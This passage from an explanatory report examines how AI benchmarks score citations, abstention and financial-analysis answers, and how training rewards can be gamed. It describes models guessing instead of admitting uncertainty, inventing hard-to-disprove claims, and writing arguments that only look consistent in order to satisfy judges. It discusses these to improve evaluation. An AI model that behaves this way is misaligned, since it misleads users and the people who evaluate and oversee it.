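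Many of these tests report one score for answers and another for evidence. *Look as You Think* (2025), for example, lists how often the answer matches and how often the marked region does. A reader can't tell from these two averages how often both are right. If 80 of 100 answers are correct and 60 of the 100 have the right evidence, anywhere from 40 to 60 could have both.

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the failure that separate scores can hide. GPT-5.4 was asked for the hourly rates in the optional years of a contract. It gave the right rates, starting at $170 for the technical lead, but cited a different price table, where the first rate is $145. A reader who checked the citation would have concluded that the correct answer was wrong.

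The CiteVQA benchmark has 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents in English and Chinese, which average 40.6 pages. The model has to draw a box around each paragraph, table or figure that supports its answer. Language models wrote the questions and found the evidence. Software masked one element at a time and labelled it crucial if a model could no longer answer the question. Ma and colleagues discarded questions that had no crucial element.

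That procedure gives each question a fairly definite correct location, but it also makes the benchmark tidier than real documents. If Halden's growth rate appears in two places, masking only one changes nothing, so the procedure would exclude a question that depends only on this figure.

A judge model grades each answer from 0 to 5, and does the same for the relevance of the cited regions. The software also computes recall, the share of crucial elements that the model has found. A box counts as a match if its overlap with the correct box is at least half of the total area that the two boxes cover. The model then earns a point for the question, under a measure called *strict attributed accuracy*, if

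$$\text{answer} \ge 4 \quad\text{and}\quad (\text{relevance} \ge 4 \ \text{ or } \ \text{recall} \ge 0.6)$$

A model can therefore earn the point by citing either the exact location or a region that the judge finds sufficiently relevant. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro found only half of the crucial evidence but still earned the point because the judge rated its citations 4 for relevance.

The table shows some of the results from spring 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest strict score of the 20 models, and Qwen3-VL-235B had the highest among the open models.

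| Model | Average answer grade (out of 100) | Recall | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 66.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 31.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 11.3% | 22.5% |

GPT-5.4's scores of 87.1 and 59 measure different things. The first is its average grade multiplied by 20, and the second, the strict score, is a share of questions. A model can average 80 by getting a 4 on all its answers, all of which are good enough for the strict score, or by getting a 5 on four fifths of its answers and a 0 on the rest, which fail. The 28-point difference between GPT-5.4's scores is therefore not the share of its correct answers that had bad evidence. Comparing each score across models is safer. GPT-5.4 had slightly better answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its strict score was 17 points lower.

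Ma and colleagues sorted the failed questions by cause. Imprecise boxes around the right element accounted for only 1 to 5 per cent of the failures, depending on the model. Citations to the wrong page or element accounted for 35 to 52 per cent, and the rest were wrong answers.

### How far to trust the benchmark

The judge was Qwen3-VL-235B, which was also one of the models under test. Ma and colleagues compared its grades with those of human experts on 200 samples and found that the averages differed by at most 0.16 on the five-point scale. This is reassuring, but graders can agree on average and still disagree about which answers deserve a 4, which the strict score depends on. The comparison used answers from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't rule out that the judge graded its own answers too high.

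The relevance route makes scores depend more on the judge. GPT-5.4's average recall was 31 per cent, so it could have reached the required 60 per cent on at most 52 per cent of the questions. At least 7 of its 59 points therefore came from the judge's opinion of relevance alone, and probably many more did.

Most open models also received smaller page images than GPT-5.4 because they can take in less input, a disadvantage that has little to do with understanding evidence. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its strict score fell from 22.5 to 11.8 per cent, while its answer grade fell only from 72.3 to 66.8.

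Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, checked the 987 questions that involve a single document and couldn't find the labelled text at the labelled place for 131 of them. They also removed questions whose documents had disappeared or changed, which left 719. Human experts had earlier rated the evidence labels in a sample of 200 at an average of 4.91 out of 5, so expert grading and a mechanical check of the location evidently catch different errors.

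Their main experiment tested whether open models fail because they can't find the evidence or because they can't write down its coordinates. Six models answered the 719 questions twice, first giving coordinates for the evidence and then quoting it. Separate software matched each quotation to a region of the document. Recall was at most 8.1 per cent with coordinates and between 25.9 and 46.9 per cent with quotations. Qwen3.5-27B's strict score rose from 16.1 to 51.5 per cent, though its answers hardly changed. So the required format is a big part of the reason open models score low in CiteVQA.

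A control in the same experiment shows that this kind of test can't measure whether a model used its sources. It replaced the model's quotations with the results of a software search of the document, using the question and the model's finished answer. For three of the six models, this search found more of the crucial evidence than the quotations did, and for the other three it came within 4 points. Evidence found this way is post-rationalization by design, because the search happens after the answer exists, yet it scores about as well on recall. Testing whether a model used its sources requires changing those sources and including a control, such as Khan and Bhuyan's run without planted words.

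### A training run under independent test

Liu, Zhang and Xiao also trained the smallest of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B, to quote better evidence. Their evaluation meets most of the conditions for an independent test. Qwen3.5-9B judged the answers and evidence during training, while Gemini 3.5 Flash judged them in the test. They calculated recall and precision from the labelled boxes, without a judge. The training questions came from another dataset, and they confirmed that no document appeared in both. They also ran the untrained model on the same test.

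| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Strict score | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Answer grade (out of 100) | 53.4 | 60.4 |
| Recall | 39.9% | 51.3% |
| Citation precision | 37.6% | 26.5% |
| Citations per answer | 2.1 | 4.6 |

After training, the model's strict score and recall improved, but it also cited more than twice as many regions, and a smaller share of them matched the labels. When Liu, Zhang and Xiao cut its citations back to the original number, the gain in recall disappeared. Reporting only the strict score and recall would make the training look like a clear success.

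The extra citations may still be useful, because the labels don't cover every passage that supports an answer. To check, the researchers removed the recall route from the strict score, so that a point required both a good answer and a good relevance grade from the test judge. The score still rose from 19.1 to 27.4 per cent. The trained model succeeded on 99 questions that the original failed, and the original succeeded on 40 that the trained model failed. These counts put the detection limit at about 5 points, so the 8.3-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. It could still be due to chance in training, since there was only one run. The test used a different judge from training, but both judges graded answers and relevance, so the two measures of quality were similar. The model probably improved, mostly by citing evidence that it used to leave out, but readers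 now have more irrelevant regions to look through.

### What a test should pay for "I don't know"

CiteVQA gives no credit for declining to answer, the same as for a wrong answer. Most tests do this, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it.

Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$ points. If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, an answer is worth $q - k(1-q)$ on average. This is more than 0 only if

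$$q > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

| Penalty $k$ | Answer if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for answering when 70% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.7 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.4 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.0 |

If an answer must have the right evidence to count as correct, $q$ is the probability that both the answer and the evidence are right. Suppose a model assigns a 90 per cent probability to its answer for Halden's growth rate being right, and a 60 per cent probability to then citing the right page. Then $q$ is 54 per cent, so the model should answer when the penalty is 1 and abstain when the penalty is 9.

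The threshold also depends on how often the judge accepts wrong answers. If it accepts one in five, a wrong answer with a nominal penalty of 1 loses only $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6$ points on average. Guessing then raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 37.5 per cent, instead of 50.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this kind of reasoning to explain why models still guess. They show that when a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave at most partial credit. They argue that a special test for invented facts won't help much while the best-known rankings continue to reward guessing.

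Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest, while a second gives the same 60 answers and guesses on the other 40, getting 5 right. If each correct answer earns 1 point and wrong answers aren't penalized, the second model scores higher, 65 to 60. Subtracting 1 point for each wrong answer lowers its score to 30 and leaves the first model's at 60.

The argument establishes what a score-maximizing model would do, not how much of the guessing in real models comes from these tests. Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk. But the proposed remedy takes little work. The instructions for each question would state a confidence target $t$ and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for errors, so a target of 90 per cent means a penalty of 9. Developers would then know the penalty in advance, and the same model could answer with less confidence when the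 target is low and abstain more often when it is high.

### Accuracy against the share answered

A model that can follow such targets produces a curve instead of a single score. The horizontal axis shows *coverage*, the share of questions the model answers, and the vertical axis shows its accuracy on those questions. GopherCite's developers traced such a curve by raising the threshold for abstention.

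A model that becomes more accurate only by declining hard questions moves along the same accuracy-coverage curve, while one that becomes more accurate at the same coverage raises the curve, which makes users better off whatever the penalty for errors. Ground-GRPO raised one model's combined score while making it decline most of the questions in ExpertQA, and without a curve it is impossible to tell which kind of improvement that was.

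Getting a model to follow a stated target has been difficult. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put the target in the prompt and set the penalty to match, but the model behaved almost identically at every target. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace much of the problem to the way GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, the mean is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the advantages are still +1 and −1 and the larger penalty has no effect. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and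 these were rare.

He and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. They also scaled down the rewards for high targets as training went on, because very large penalties made it unstable. When the target was raised from 10 to 90 per cent, the share of questions their model, based on Qwen3-4B, declined to answer rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68 to 81 per cent.

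The next table turns these figures into approximate results for 100 questions. They are averages over eight benchmarks, so the products are rough.

| Target | Declined | Right | Wrong | Score, $k=0$ | Score, $k=1$ | Score, $k=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 55 | 26 | 55 | 29 | −179 |
| 90% | 49 | 41 | 10 | 41 | 31 | −49 |

The cautious setting avoids 16 wrong answers and gives up 14 right ones. With a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, that is a slight gain. With a penalty of 9, the model would have scored higher by declining every question, because its 81 per cent accuracy is below the 90 per cent target. Stating a target changes the model's behaviour but doesn't guarantee that accuracy, so developers still have to measure it.

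### Can we believe the reported gains?

In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that many of the gains from this kind of training are less certain than they look. They accept that the training works, but say researchers often count other things as improvement, such as extra attempts, fewer abstentions and test questions the model has already seen.

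Extra attempts can raise a model's score substantially. A common measure, *pass@k*, counts a question as solved if any of $k$ attempts is right (this $k$ is unrelated to the penalty). A model with a 30 per cent chance on each attempt solves 30 per cent of questions with one attempt and $1-0.7^5$, or 83 per cent, with five. Giving the trained model five attempts and the original model only one would therefore show a gain of 53 percentage points even if training had changed nothing.

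Tu and colleagues retested seven trained models under the same conditions to find out how much testing conditions matter. The largest discrepancy was for Open-RS3-1.5B, which had a published score of 46.7 per cent on a 2024 mathematics competition but scored 30.9 per cent in the retest, though a gap this large was exceptional. In the 14 comparisons they list, the published score was higher eight times and lower six times, and on average it was about 2 points higher than the retest score. This is good evidence that scores depend on testing conditions, but weaker evidence that researchers consistently inflate them. Because the retest compares two scores for the same trained model, it doesn't directly measure how much the model gained from training.

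Their evidence on abstention is more worrying. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a version trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning left only 63. On the questions both attempted, the original model's accuracy was 17.4 per cent and the trained version's was 17.1 per cent. The trained version was no more accurate but rarely abstained, so its lucky guesses would have raised its score on a test that didn't penalise wrong answers. Reinforcement learning may not be the cause, since a version trained only by imitation left 76 unanswered. The larger DeepSeek-R1 also abstained much less than DeepSeek-V3, but accuracy on the questions both attempted rose from 27.5 to 34.6 per cent, so some of that gain was real.

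Tu and colleagues looked for questions the models had already seen by showing them the first 80 per cent of a problem and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right answer to 58 per cent of the problems in MATH-500, an older set, and to none from a 2025 competition. Memorization probably explains most of this difference, but the competition problems are also harder, and a good solver can sometimes guess how an easy problem ends.

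Tu and colleagues present some of the opposing evidence themselves. They cite work in which long training produced solutions that the original model didn't reach by repeated sampling. They also cite work in which the gains from training were larger when an answer counted only if its reasoning was valid too. A plausible reason is that a model given many attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which makes the untrained model look better than it is. Scoring answers and evidence together could also correct for such lucky answers.

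Tu and colleagues recommend that researchers give both models the same number of attempts, repeat the evaluation with at least three random seeds, and report abstentions and accuracy on shared questions. If a judge model grades the answers, they also want researchers to report its scores under several wordings of its instructions. They studied mathematics, code and factual questions, but did not test citation rewards. A fair comparison for those rewards would also have to hold the number of citations and searches equal, as the vanishing gain in recall in Liu, Zhang and Xiao's work shows.

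## What does reliability mean for questions about finance?

Company accounts contain many figures that look alike, so a model can copy a real figure from a filing and still answer the wrong question. The table lists seven requirements for a reliable answer. The examples all concern one question about Halden Foods: by what percentage did the group's revenue grow in 2025, according to accounts published by March 2026?

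| Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Right company and reporting scope | The model uses the revenue of the frozen-food segment. |
| Right period | It compares the last quarter of 2025 with the last quarter of 2024. |
| Right unit and currency | It takes one year's revenue in dollars and the other's in euros. |
| Figure as known on the stated date | It uses $530 million, from a correction that Halden published in June 2026. |
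| Right formula | It divides the increase by the revenue for 2025. |
| Source that a reader can reopen | It cites a web page that always shows the latest figures, so next year's reader finds different ones. |
| Same answer on repeated runs | It answers 12.5 per cent once and 11.1 per cent the next time, from the same documents. |

The failure over dates is unusual because either figure can be the correct answer. Someone reconstructing what investors knew in March 2026 needs the original $540 million, and someone valuing the company today needs the corrected $530 million. A checker can't choose between them unless the question states a date.

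### When the definition decides the answer

Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) is a test of the work that junior financial analysts do. One of its questions is whether the US health insurer Centene had to pay its customers a rebate in 2020 or 2025. US rules set a minimum for the *medical loss ratio*, the share of premiums that an insurer spends on medical care. The minimum is 80 or 85 per cent, depending on the type of plan, and an insurer that spends less must return some of the money.

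The model divided Centene's medical costs by its premium revenue and got 86.22 per cent for 2020 and 91.92 per cent for 2025. Both are above 85, so it answered that Centene as a whole owed no rebate. Centene's accounts also give a larger revenue total that includes services. Dividing by that total gives 83.11 per cent for 2020, which is below 85 and would suggest that Centene might have owed a rebate. Every number in the second calculation comes from the filings and the arithmetic is right, but the rules don't count service revenue.

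The answer also depends on the reporting scope. The minimums apply to individual plans in individual states, and some of Centene's plans fell short. The company recorded $238 million in rebates owed under one of the laws at the end of 2020 and $294 million at the end of 2025, so "no" is correct only for the company as a whole. The model's answer included a note about this and passed every check. A reward that checked only for the word "no" would have been just as high without the note, although a reader who asked whether Centene "had to pay a rebate" might well want to know about the $294 million.

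Vals AI requires each of its questions to have one correct answer and no competing interpretations. The Centene question shows that meeting this requirement is hard, even for experts who choose the wording.

### From 537 questions to 927

Vals AI, a company that tests language models, built the first version of Finance Agent in 2025 with researchers at Stanford and a large bank. Its 537 questions mostly require research in documents that public companies file with the SEC, the US securities regulator. Some ask for a single figure, such as Salesforce's revenue in one quarter. Harder ones, such as how much Amazon could afford to spend on acquisitions, take several steps. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 answered 48.3 per cent correctly, at an average cost of $3.69 per answer.

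The first version told models to answer as if the date were 7 April 2025. In version 1.1, from early 2026, Vals AI also replaced many relative dates, such as "current year", with fixed ones. This makes the required period clear, but the instruction doesn't keep later documents out of a web search, so a model can still find a corrected figure and use it by mistake. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led version 1.1 with 64.37 per cent.

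Vals AI released version 2 on 12 May 2026. It has 927 questions, 450 of which form a private test set, and it requires more precise numbers and more combining of documents. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 51.51 per cent on it. Models have six tools:

- a search of EDGAR, the SEC's public database of filings;
- a web search;
- a program that downloads a web page;
- a program that answers queries about the downloaded text;
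- a calculator;
- a record of past share prices.

Most of the strongest models used the calculator more than any other tool. Weaker models used a larger share of their calls to search, often without finding the information needed.

The models also differed in precision. One task was to value a company by *discounted cash flow*, which means forecasting the cash the company will generate and reducing future amounts to their value today. Claude Opus 4.7 finished in 12 turns and passed most of the checks. GPT-5.4 Nano, a much smaller model, took 34 turns, and its numbers were close but not close enough to be marked correct.

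### One wrong fact can cost everything

Version 2 divides each question into weighted checks and marks some as *dealbreakers*, facts or numbers without which the answer is useless. An answer that fails a dealbreaker scores 0. Any other answer scores the weighted average of its checks. Suppose a question about Halden has four equally weighted checks, and the revenue figure is the only dealbreaker. An answer that fails only one of the other checks scores 75 per cent, but an answer with the wrong revenue scores 0 even if it passes the other three checks.

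The dealbreaker rule penalises a wrong segment much more heavily than the reward Tencent's researchers used for tool calls, where a call for the wrong segment kept 92 per cent of its points. As a training reward, the rule might give a weak model too little to learn from, because most of its answers would score 0. Like most tests, it also gives an honest refusal no more credit than a wrong answer.

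Three judge models from different companies grade the answers. On 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score, 65.40 per cent. The best score varied widely by question type, and different models led in different categories.

| Type of question | Best score |
|---|---|
| Comparing results with forecasts and company guidance | 84.8% |
| Finding and calculating reported figures | 81.8% |
| Reconciling official profit with a company's adjusted figures | 60.5% |
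| Comparing the valuations of similar companies | 52.0% |
| Comparing the prices paid in past takeovers | 49.8% |
| Building financial models | 34.5% |

Vals AI also reports the share of answers that pass every check. It gives the best result as 50.88 per cent in one place and 55.79 per cent in another, perhaps because it updated only one of the figures. By either figure, the best model gave a complete answer only about half the time.

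Finance Agent 2.1 has since replaced version 2. Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), which combines tests from finance, coding, law and tax, gives two finance scores for each of its 15 leading models. The first appears to be for Finance Agent 2.1, judging by the order of the tests in the index's formula. On 25 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest of these scores, 69.5 per cent, though a model outside the 15 could have scored higher. The table shows four of the seven models that have scores on both versions.

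| Model | Version 2 | Version 2.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.4% | 67.7% | +2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.6% | 67.8% | +9.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52.0% | 61.8% | +9.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.5% | 60.4% | +6.9 |

All seven models scored higher on the new version, by between 2 and 10 points, and Gemini 4 Argon's lead of nearly 7 points over Claude Opus 5.5 disappeared. The models were the same, so the changes must come from the test or the way Vals AI ran it. The rise from 48.3 per cent in 2025 to 69.5 per cent in 2026 therefore can't measure how much models have improved. Better evidence of progress comes from version 1.1, where the questions and scoring were the same for every model. GPT-5 scored 52.15 per cent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 59.96.

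### The same question three times

Vals AI ran every model three times on version 2 and published the mean. This makes the ranking more dependable, but users can't tell from a mean whether they would get the same answer if they asked again. Suppose answers are either right or wrong and a model averages 60 per cent. It could be right on the same 60 questions out of 100 in every run. Or it could have a 60 per cent chance on each question in each run, in which case it would be right all three times on only $0.6^3$, or about 22 per cent, of them.

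The first model is much more useful, because users can learn which kinds of question it handles well. A developer could show the difference by publishing the share of questions a model gets right in all three runs. Agreement between runs alone would be a poor measure, since a model that always reads the wrong row also gives the same answer every time.

### A correct figure with an incomplete explanation

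A matching figure can also distract from weaknesses in the rest of an answer. One question in version 1.1 asked how the number of shares Netflix bought back changed between the last quarters of 2023 and 2024. The model found both annual reports, added up the monthly figures, and correctly reported a fall of 78.72 per cent, from 5,477,608 shares to 1,165,827. It linked to both filings, so a reader can reopen them. Vals AI shows the answer with a full score.

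The model's answer also included the claim that the fall was largely due to higher share prices. Its own table shows that higher prices explain only part of the fall. Multiplying the shares by the average prices shows that Netflix spent about $2.5 billion in the first quarter and $0.9 billion in the second. Another $2.5 billion at the higher prices would have bought about 3.2 million shares, a fall of 42 per cent, so the rest of the drop came from lower spending.

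A judge comparing the answer with the reference figure had no reason to check the added explanation, because the question didn't ask for one. But an investor might remember the explanation longer than the percentage. A reward based on the final figure doesn't discourage such additions, and a reward for citations wouldn't have penalized this one, because the answer cited two genuine sources.

### Scoring the route to the answer

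FinSearchComp, an earlier test by Hu and colleagues, has 635 expert-written questions covering current data, historical data and longer investigations. It marks only the final answer as right or wrong. In *FinFIRST*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) object that this doesn't show whether a model failed because it chose a bad source, copied the wrong number, misunderstood a definition or miscalculated. It also doesn't show whether a correct answer had any evidence behind it.

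FinFIRST has 123 questions by more than 50 finance professionals. For each question, an expert recorded the answer, the calculation, and the exact page, table or data series that contains each figure. The record also includes the unit, currency and reporting scope, and other acceptable sources and definitions. If the answer can change over time, the expert noted the cutoff date, the source's publication date and the version used. A later checker can therefore reopen the same evidence and tell an original figure from a corrected one, which are two of the easiest requirements to neglect.

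A second expert then solved every question from scratch. When the two solutions differed, reviewers decided based on the strongest evidence rather than by vote. Of the roughly 1,260 proposed questions, 123 passed all the checks.

One question asks for Meta's 2025 advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all US social media advertising revenue. The model has to add four quarterly figures from Meta, which come to $85.278 billion, and divide by $117.70 billion from an industry report. The right answer is 72.45 per cent. Out of 100 points, 20 are for identifying the two sources, 50 for the figures and 30 for the calculation and the final answer. Three faulty answers would score as follows:

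| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Right sources and figures, but a mistake in the division | 80 |
| Right sources, but one of Meta's quarters comes from the wrong year | 40 |
| "72.45 per cent", with no sources or working | at most 10 |

An answer-only reward would give the last one full marks and the others nothing. The detailed score gives a developer much more information about what to fix. But Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it would be risky as the only training reward, because a wrong answer can earn 80 points.

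In the Meta question, Meta's figure includes Canada but the industry figure doesn't, so 72.45 per cent overstates Meta's share of the US market. The answer is still correct because this is exactly the calculation requested, but a model earns no points for warning the reader about the mismatch.

Wang and colleagues tested 15 model configurations with web search, a tool for opening pages, and Python. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 87.59 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the most completely successful answers, 88 out of 123 questions (71.54 per cent). With so few questions, that percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so small differences between models could be due to chance. Both models had helped the researchers find faults in the questions before the test, which could have affected their results in ways that are hard to predict.

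Every model did worse at calculating and forming the answer than at finding the figures. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had nearly equal totals, at 80.61 and 80.83 per cent, but different weaknesses. GLM-5.3 was much better at choosing sources, scoring 78.56 per cent against 70.70. A company that needs an audit trail would have a good reason to prefer GLM-5.3, but could not see this from the totals alone.

### Checking the claims nobody asked for

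*AgenticFinBench* (NashNova Research, 2026) covers requests with no reference answer, such as those for an investment plan or an analysis of how an event affects a company. NashNova Research took 230 questions from real users' requests, 189 in Chinese and 41 in English. A language model wrote a list of criteria for each question without seeing any answers.

The researchers then ran another check, an *audit* of the individual claims in each answer. The auditor first looks for support in the *trace*, the record of everything the model's tools returned. A calculation counts as support if its inputs are in the trace, but the model's own reasoning doesn't. The auditor then decides whether the claim is true, using outside sources if necessary.

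| | Evidence confirms the claim | Evidence contradicts it | Evidence is insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trace supports it | Grounded | Grounded | Grounded |
| The trace doesn't support it | Verified but ungrounded | Hallucinated | Unverified |

"Grounded" here means only that the supporting material was available to the model. If a database wrongly gives Halden's revenue as $450 million and the model repeats it, the claim is grounded but false. The false claim can still lower the score, even though the error came from the database. A grounded claim may also have come from the model's memory rather than from the available material.

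Both steps are necessary. If the auditor had called every ungrounded claim a hallucination, 43 to 91 per cent of the claims it flagged would have been true. True but ungrounded claims are still a weakness in financial work, because a colleague should be able to trace a figure without repeating the research.

An answer can earn up to 100 points from the criteria, and it loses points for confirmed errors. A minor error deducts 3 points, a major one 12 and a critical one 25. A critical error, such as one that reverses the main conclusion, also limits the total to 60. An answer that earned 95 points would drop to 83 with one major error, and to 60 with one critical error. Several claims that repeat the same mistake count as one error, so an answer that gives the same wrong revenue figure five times loses points for it only once.

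The audit changed the ranking of the 18 configurations. The one that scored highest on the criteria alone lost 7.58 points and fell to fourth place. This supports checking claims separately, since a well-organized report can meet the criteria and still contain false figures. Average scores were also lower on the most complex tasks (79.18) than on simple retrieval (89.44). The models had particular trouble explaining how events affect profits or share prices, and comparing companies on a consistent basis.

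A *harness* is the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. In a comparison of three models in three harnesses, the choice of harness explained 28.6 per cent of the variation in how often answers contained true but ungrounded claims, while the choice of model explained 8.8 per cent. A developer who wants answers that rest on retrieved evidence may therefore gain more from changing the harness than the model, though three of each is a small sample.

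Using the audit's scoring as a training reward would create a bad incentive, because the audit deducts points only for claims that evidence contradicts. A model that invents Halden's market share risks a penalty if somebody publishes the real one, but a figure that it invents and attributes to a private conversation with a supplier may be impossible to disprove. Training could push the model towards claims that are hard to disprove. To prevent this, the reward would have to penalize important claims that no evidence supports, even when nobody can show that they are false.

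### What a trusted database solves

A database of company filings prevents the model from inventing documents, as long as the software accepts only documents in the database. The reader also knows that each figure comes from the company itself, and anyone can reopen the filings later because the SEC keeps old ones.

A good database can also enforce some of the other requirements. Suppose it stores the following records for Halden:

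| Scope | Period | Item | Value | Currency | Filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 2025 | Revenue | 540 million | US dollars | February 2026 |
| Group | 2025 | Revenue | 530 million | US dollars | June 2026 |
| Frozen food | 2025 | Revenue | 108 million | US dollars | February 2026 |

For a question about what investors knew in March 2026, a program can discard everything filed later and return $540 million. It can also reject the third record because the question asks about the group. Neither step needs a judge model, so a training system could check every tool call this way with almost no computation. But this works only if the database keeps the February record after the correction arrives. Many financial services show only the latest value, so the original answer can't be reproduced from them.

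The model still has to turn the user's words into these fields. A user who asks how Halden "did" last year hasn't specified revenue or profit, or whether "last year" means the calendar year or the company's financial year. The best response may be to ask which they mean, but none of the rewards for tool calls described so far credits the model for asking a useful question.

Access to filings also doesn't guarantee that a model will combine the figures properly. Every model in Finance Agent could search EDGAR, yet even the top scorer missed about a third of the available credit. The best models did well at finding and calculating reported figures but much worse at comparing several companies, because each company defines adjusted profit differently and puts important items in different footnotes. The filings contain the necessary information, but no single table lists the comparable figures.

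### Right formulas, wrong numbers

Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) nearly removes the search problem by giving the model the source files. The model must use them to build a complete financial spreadsheet, which would take an expert at least five hours. The spreadsheet must also update correctly when a user changes an assumption.

Each task comes in two forms. In the first, the model fills in a template, and a program compares every cell with an expert's version. In the second, the model builds the spreadsheet from scratch and is scored by checks on whether the numbers are right, the formulas use the right cells, and the layout and sources follow professional conventions. The table gives the share of checks passed in the second form.

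| Model | Numbers | Formulas | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 87% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, leader on 20 October 2026 | 64% | 89% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 89% | 87% |

A formula passes if it points to the right cells, even when one of those cells contains a wrong number. In a long chain of calculations, an early mistake can make many later numbers wrong even though their formulas are correct. If a result depends on 30 steps and each has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the whole chain is right only about 74 per cent of the time.

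The scores across tasks fit this explanation. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87 per cent on summaries of customer data, where a mistake usually affects only one part of the answer. It scored 70 per cent on both discounted cash flow and leveraged buyouts (company purchases financed mostly with debt), which each require one long chain of calculations.

The three columns don't fully explain the overall scores. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 69 per cent of the number checks, more than any other model, along with 87 per cent of the formula checks and 81 per cent of the presentation checks. But its overall score for building from scratch was 53.5 per cent, lower than any of those three pass rates. The breakdown probably leaves out some failed attempts, so it is a better guide to where a model makes mistakes than to which model is best.

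These results show the risk of rewarding a calculation only for reading the right cells. Almost nine in ten of the formulas would have earned that reward, but more than a third of the numbers were wrong. A developer needs to check the numbers too, preferably at several points along the chain. If the first wrong number appears at step 4 of 30, a penalty at that step identifies the mistake, whereas a penalty for the final result applies to all 30 steps.

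A spreadsheet can give correct results under one set of assumptions and still be unreliable. A model could type 540 into a cell instead of calculating it, and the error would stay hidden until somebody changed the price forecast. A program can catch this by changing an input and checking whether the results move as they should, much as altering a source tests whether an answer depends on it.

### Questions that only the future can answer

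No filing contains the answer to a question like "Will Halden's share price rise next month?" Finance Agent excludes such questions by requiring each question to have a single correct answer. NashNova Research accepted open-ended questions for *AgenticFinBench* but removed requests for guaranteed returns and for specific prices at which to trade.

A developer could wait a month and use the market's result as the reward. That result is easy to obtain and hard to dispute, but it is a poor measure of whether the decision was sensible, because a careful analysis can lose money after an unforeseen event such as a factory fire, and a guess can make money by luck. Suppose good research raises the chance of correctly predicting the direction of a share price from 50 to 55 per cent. A developer would need about 780 independent predictions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.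 Shares tend to rise and fall together, so predictions made on the same day provide much less information than the same number of independent predictions.

Suppose a model being trained with GRPO writes eight answers about Halden on the same day. Five recommend buying, three recommend selling, and the price goes up. All five "buy" answers earn the same reward, including one with invented evidence, and training makes all of them more likely. It makes the three "sell" answers less likely, even if one was based on a serious problem in the accounts that investors hadn't yet noticed. Some of this luck averages out over thousands of questions, but answers that reach the same decision still earn the same reward whether their evidence is good or bad.

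Trade-R1, a training method for this kind of decision, scales the market reward by how consistent the evidence, the reasoning and the decision are with one another. The evidence should support the reasoning, the reasoning should lead to the decision, and the decision should fit the evidence. A model that describes falling sales and then recommends buying without explanation would score badly on the last two criteria.

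The details of the scaling matter. Suppose the consistency score $c$ runs from 0 to 1, and a developer simply multiplies the return by it:

| | Return | Return × $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Well-supported decision, $c = 0.9$ | +4% | +3.6 |
| Lucky guess, $c = 0.2$ | +4% | +0.8 |
| Well-supported decision, $c = 0.9$ | −4% | −3.6 |
| Unlucky guess, $c = 0.2$ | −4% | −0.8 |

This works for gains but not for losses, where the well-supported decision receives the larger penalty. A model could then improve its reward on an expected loss by reasoning badly. One solution is to multiply losses by $2-c$ instead. The well-supported decision then gets −4.4 and the guess −7.2, so better support improves the reward for both gains and losses.

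Consistency is still a limited test, because a model's evidence, reasoning and decision can agree perfectly even when it starts with the revenue of the wrong segment. The consistency score also depends on a judge, and a model may learn to write arguments that only look consistent, as models have learned to persuade human raters. Scaling the reward by consistency therefore works best after a program has separately checked the figures against the filings, which it can do before anyone knows what the market will do.

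Developers usually test financial prediction models on past data so they don't have to wait for outcomes, but a model may have already learned those outcomes in training. For example, a model trained on text from 2026 may be able to "predict" a company's 2025 collapse without any forecasting skill. Hiding the company's name helps, but the model may still recognize the company from its figures. Training only on text from before the test date is safer but usually produces a weaker model. The most convincing test is to record predictions before the outcomes are known and wait, but this yields few results in the first months.
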